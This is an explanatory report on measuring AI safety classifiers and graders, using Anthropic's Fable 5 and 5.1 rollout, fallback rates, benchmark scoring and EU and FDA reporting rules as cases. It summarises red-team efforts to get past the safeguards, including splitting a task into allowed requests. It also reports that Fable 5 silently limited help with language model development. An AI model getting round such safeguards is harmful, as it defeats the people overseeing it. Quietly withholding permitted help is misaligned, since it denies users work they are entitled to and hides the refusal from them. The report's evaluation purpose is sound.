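A company choosing between two models may not need their exact failure rates, but it does need to know which model fails less often. Suppose model B is safer than model A, but its refusals explain at length the danger it is declining to help with, and the judge sometimes misclassifies these explanations as compliance. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both models, but its false-positive rate is 1% for A and 4% for B.

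| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful responses | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Harmful responses flagged, as a share of all responses | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Harmless responses flagged, as a share of all responses | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Apparent rate | 3.7% | 5.7% |

Model B produces a third less harm than model A, but the uncalibrated detector makes it appear to produce about 50% more. Correcting each model's measured rate for the detector's error rates on that model restores the correct ranking.

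A much smaller difference would still mislead the company. If the judge's false-positive rate were 1.9% for B, the two models would appear equally safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 2%, the company would need about 2,300 labelled harmless responses from each model. Comparisons between defences have the same problem, since a defence that makes a model explain its refusals can look worse than one that makes it refuse in a single sentence.

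#### Gradings that affect a published comparison

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much a safety score can depend on the grader. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic had deliberately made the grader strict, and the grader flagged many responses that actively discouraged drug use.

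Whether those flags are errors depends on the policy. If 31% of the flags on Fable 5.1 were errors and none of those on Opus 5 were, the two models would be equally safe. The published margins of error, 0.73 and 0.16 percentage points, don't rule this out, because they account for sampling error and not for a grader that treats two styles of response differently. The ranking also depends on the product. With the system prompt from Anthropic's Claude.ai website, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%, reversing the order.

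The same document describes a test Anthropic reran after changing its grader. In the test, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to a protected model to try to complete a cyberattack task. Anthropic upgraded the model that checks for cheating, removed two tasks, added seven, isolated the test environment better and standardised on eight runs per model. It then retested four models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Because so much changed at once, a difference from earlier results can't be attributed to the grader. But Anthropic was right to retest the older models, because comparing Fable 5.1's new results with Fable 5's old ones would have mixed changes in the test with changes in the model.

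Another test in the document, ExploitGym, measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. An automatic check confirms that the attack worked, then the model under test judges whether its own attack used the intended flaw. Because each model is its own judge, each score may contain different errors.

Human review can also change a result greatly. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 possible successes. Anthropic's review found that one was permitted work and that the other ten relied on splitting the task into requests that its policy allows. Only four of those ten led to a working attack, each with help from a weaker model. This reading is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in a low count, so it is useful that the document also includes the original 11.

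### How strictly to filter users

Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competitor. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. They would sometimes flag harmless requests, but fewer than 5% of sessions on average fell back to Opus.

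Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and regarded this as routine defensive work, but still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

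The company then began to loosen the filters. The table shows the main changes and what each published figure measures.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with broad classifiers | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Correct and false flags together |
| July 1 | Return with a new cyber classifier | Technique blocked in over 99% of cases | Sensitivity to one known technique |
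| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Correct and false flags together |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with looser cyber rules | About 60% fewer interventions per session | Correct and false flags together, under a new policy |

#### Why a fallback rate is not a false-positive rate

A fallback rate per session differs from a false-positive rate because it includes correct flags and because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a 5% fallback rate per session would mean the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of requests.

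The average fallback rate also doesn't show which users are most affected. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology, and the classifier triggers a fallback in 95% of those and 2% of all others. The overall rate is 4.8%, which fits the published figure, but biologists can hardly use the model. If half of them leave, the overall rate falls to 3.4% even though the classifier hasn't improved.

Policy changes make the figures even harder to compare. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* first claims a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives, but later describes it as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of the drop came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Suppose the old filter intervened 40 times in 1,000 sessions: 15 times for vulnerability searches, 20 for harmless coding that the policy allowed and 5 for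 prohibited requests. Allowing the searches removes 15 interventions. If a better classifier also cuts the false alarms on harmless coding from 20 to 11, total interventions fall by 60%, to 16, but false alarms as the old policy defined them fall by only 45%.

The August figure changed in a similar way. Anthropic originally reported 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, it said the same update made the classifiers fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description would mean a lower false-positive rate for one kind of request, which is different from fewer biology-related fallbacks overall.

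"False positive" has two meanings in these documents. The system card uses it for blocked requests that the classifier was not intended to block, while the September announcement uses it for harmless content that the system flags. In June, blocking a programmer who asked Fable 5 to check their own code for vulnerabilities could count as a false positive only under the second definition, because Anthropic meant to block such requests. Anthropic's published rules for its cyber classifiers warn that the intended behaviour may change, so anyone reporting an error rate needs to say which version of the rules it is based on.

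#### What the figures show about misses

Anthropic published several tests of whether attackers could get past the classifiers. At launch, the classifiers blocked every offensive cyber task in tests where no one tried to evade them. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that could have harmful or legitimate uses. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. By the rule of three, no successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% for that attacker.

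These results are good evidence that the filters are hard to bypass, but they don't measure what share of real harmful requests the filters miss. To estimate that share, people would have to label a random sample of unflagged sessions. Anthropic had the data to do this, because at launch it required 30-day retention of Fable 5 traffic, partly to detect new attacks.

One of its tests did use real traffic. Anthropic took vulnerability-finding requests from conversations that its monitoring probes had flagged, and had a language model grade them. This takes less work than searching all traffic, but the sample can't include requests that the probes missed. If the classifiers miss similar requests, the test will overstate their sensitivity.

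For the August biology update, Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use content. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't measure how often the classifier still catches dangerous requests. If 2 of every 100 old fallbacks were for dangerous requests, the 15 that remain could include both or neither.

#### The company's reasons and the users' complaints

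Anthropic's case for strict filters is reasonable. It argued that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and that a single misuse could be catastrophic. It also blocks a margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. If a miss is thousands of times as bad as a false alarm, the cost formula given earlier can justify a very low threshold.

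But the classifiers also harmed users, and at first Anthropic hid some of that harm. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was limiting its help with advanced language model development without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it made the restriction visible, apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hiding a filter's interventions also deprives the developer of evidence, because users can't report false positives they don't know about.

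Publishing the false-positive rate for each affected group would let outsiders judge this trade-off. Biologists could see how likely the filter was to wrongly block them, and Anthropic could show how much the rate fell as it revised the classifiers.

#### Benchmark scores with a filter inside

Fallbacks also made it hard for outsiders to measure how capable Fable 5 was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's API refused flagged requests unless the tester chose to send them to Opus 4.8. Claude Code switched to Opus automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had answered.

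The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with fallbacks and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% and ranked second by the first method, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th by the second. Nearly 38 of the 93 points therefore came from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its tasks triggered the filters.

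The higher score is useful for measuring what a customer gets from the whole system, and the lower one for measuring what Fable 5 itself will provide. A third option, used in Agents' Last Exam, is to compare models only on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. But the filter determined which tasks remained, so the result doesn't apply to biology or cybersecurity.

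In Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. Fable 5 got zero for every task that its safeguards interrupted, while an Opus model completed any that Fable 5.1's safeguards interrupted. Some of the 14-point improvement may therefore come from the scoring. Anthropic discloses this difference in a note below the results, but a reader who looks only at the table would attribute the whole gain to the model.

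### Official rules on reporting error rates

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from small firms, to publish at least once a year indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools they use to moderate content. Article 42 requires the largest platforms and search engines to report every six months and to give the accuracy indicators for each official EU language. That breakdown is valuable because detectors' errors can vary greatly between languages.

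However, the Act doesn't define accuracy or the rate of error. Suppose a platform automatically removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals, and the platform restores 200 of those posts. It could report an error rate of 2% of removals or 40% of appeals, and neither figure would include the harmful posts it missed. Plain accuracy would be even less informative where harm is rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that the Act's purpose supports reading "accuracy" as precision and recall.

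The Act is aimed at services that carry or host users' content, so it is less clear whether it covers a guard model inside a chatbot. AI developers could look to medicine for a more exact way of reporting. The FDA's nonbinding statistical guidance for diagnostic tests recommends giving sensitivity and specificity with 95% intervals, each as both a fraction and a percentage. The fraction shows whether "100%" means 5 out of 5 or 500 out of 500.

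### What a decision-maker should ask for

Anyone using a detector's results to approve a model, compare defences or set a filter should ask for at least these figures:

1. **What the detector measured:** the definition of the fault, the versions of the detector and the policy, the threshold, and whether the figures count requests, responses, sessions or whole tasks.
2. **Sensitivity:** a fraction with an interval, for each kind of harm. For a filter, this should include a separate figure for requests that the model would otherwise answer.
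3. **False-positive rate:** a fraction with an interval, on ordinary traffic and for each group of users likely to trigger the filter. For a comparison, each model or defence needs its own figure.
4. **Results in use:** the flag rate, the share of a random sample of flags that people confirmed, and the number of faulty items they found in a random sample of unflagged ones.
5. **The corrected rate of harm:** an estimate whose interval includes the uncertainty in the detector's error rates.
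6. **Date and changes:** when the developer measured the error rates, and what has changed since in the traffic, the model, the detector or the policy.
7. **Treatment of blocked items:** whether a benchmark score counts them as failures, leaves them out or includes another model's answers.
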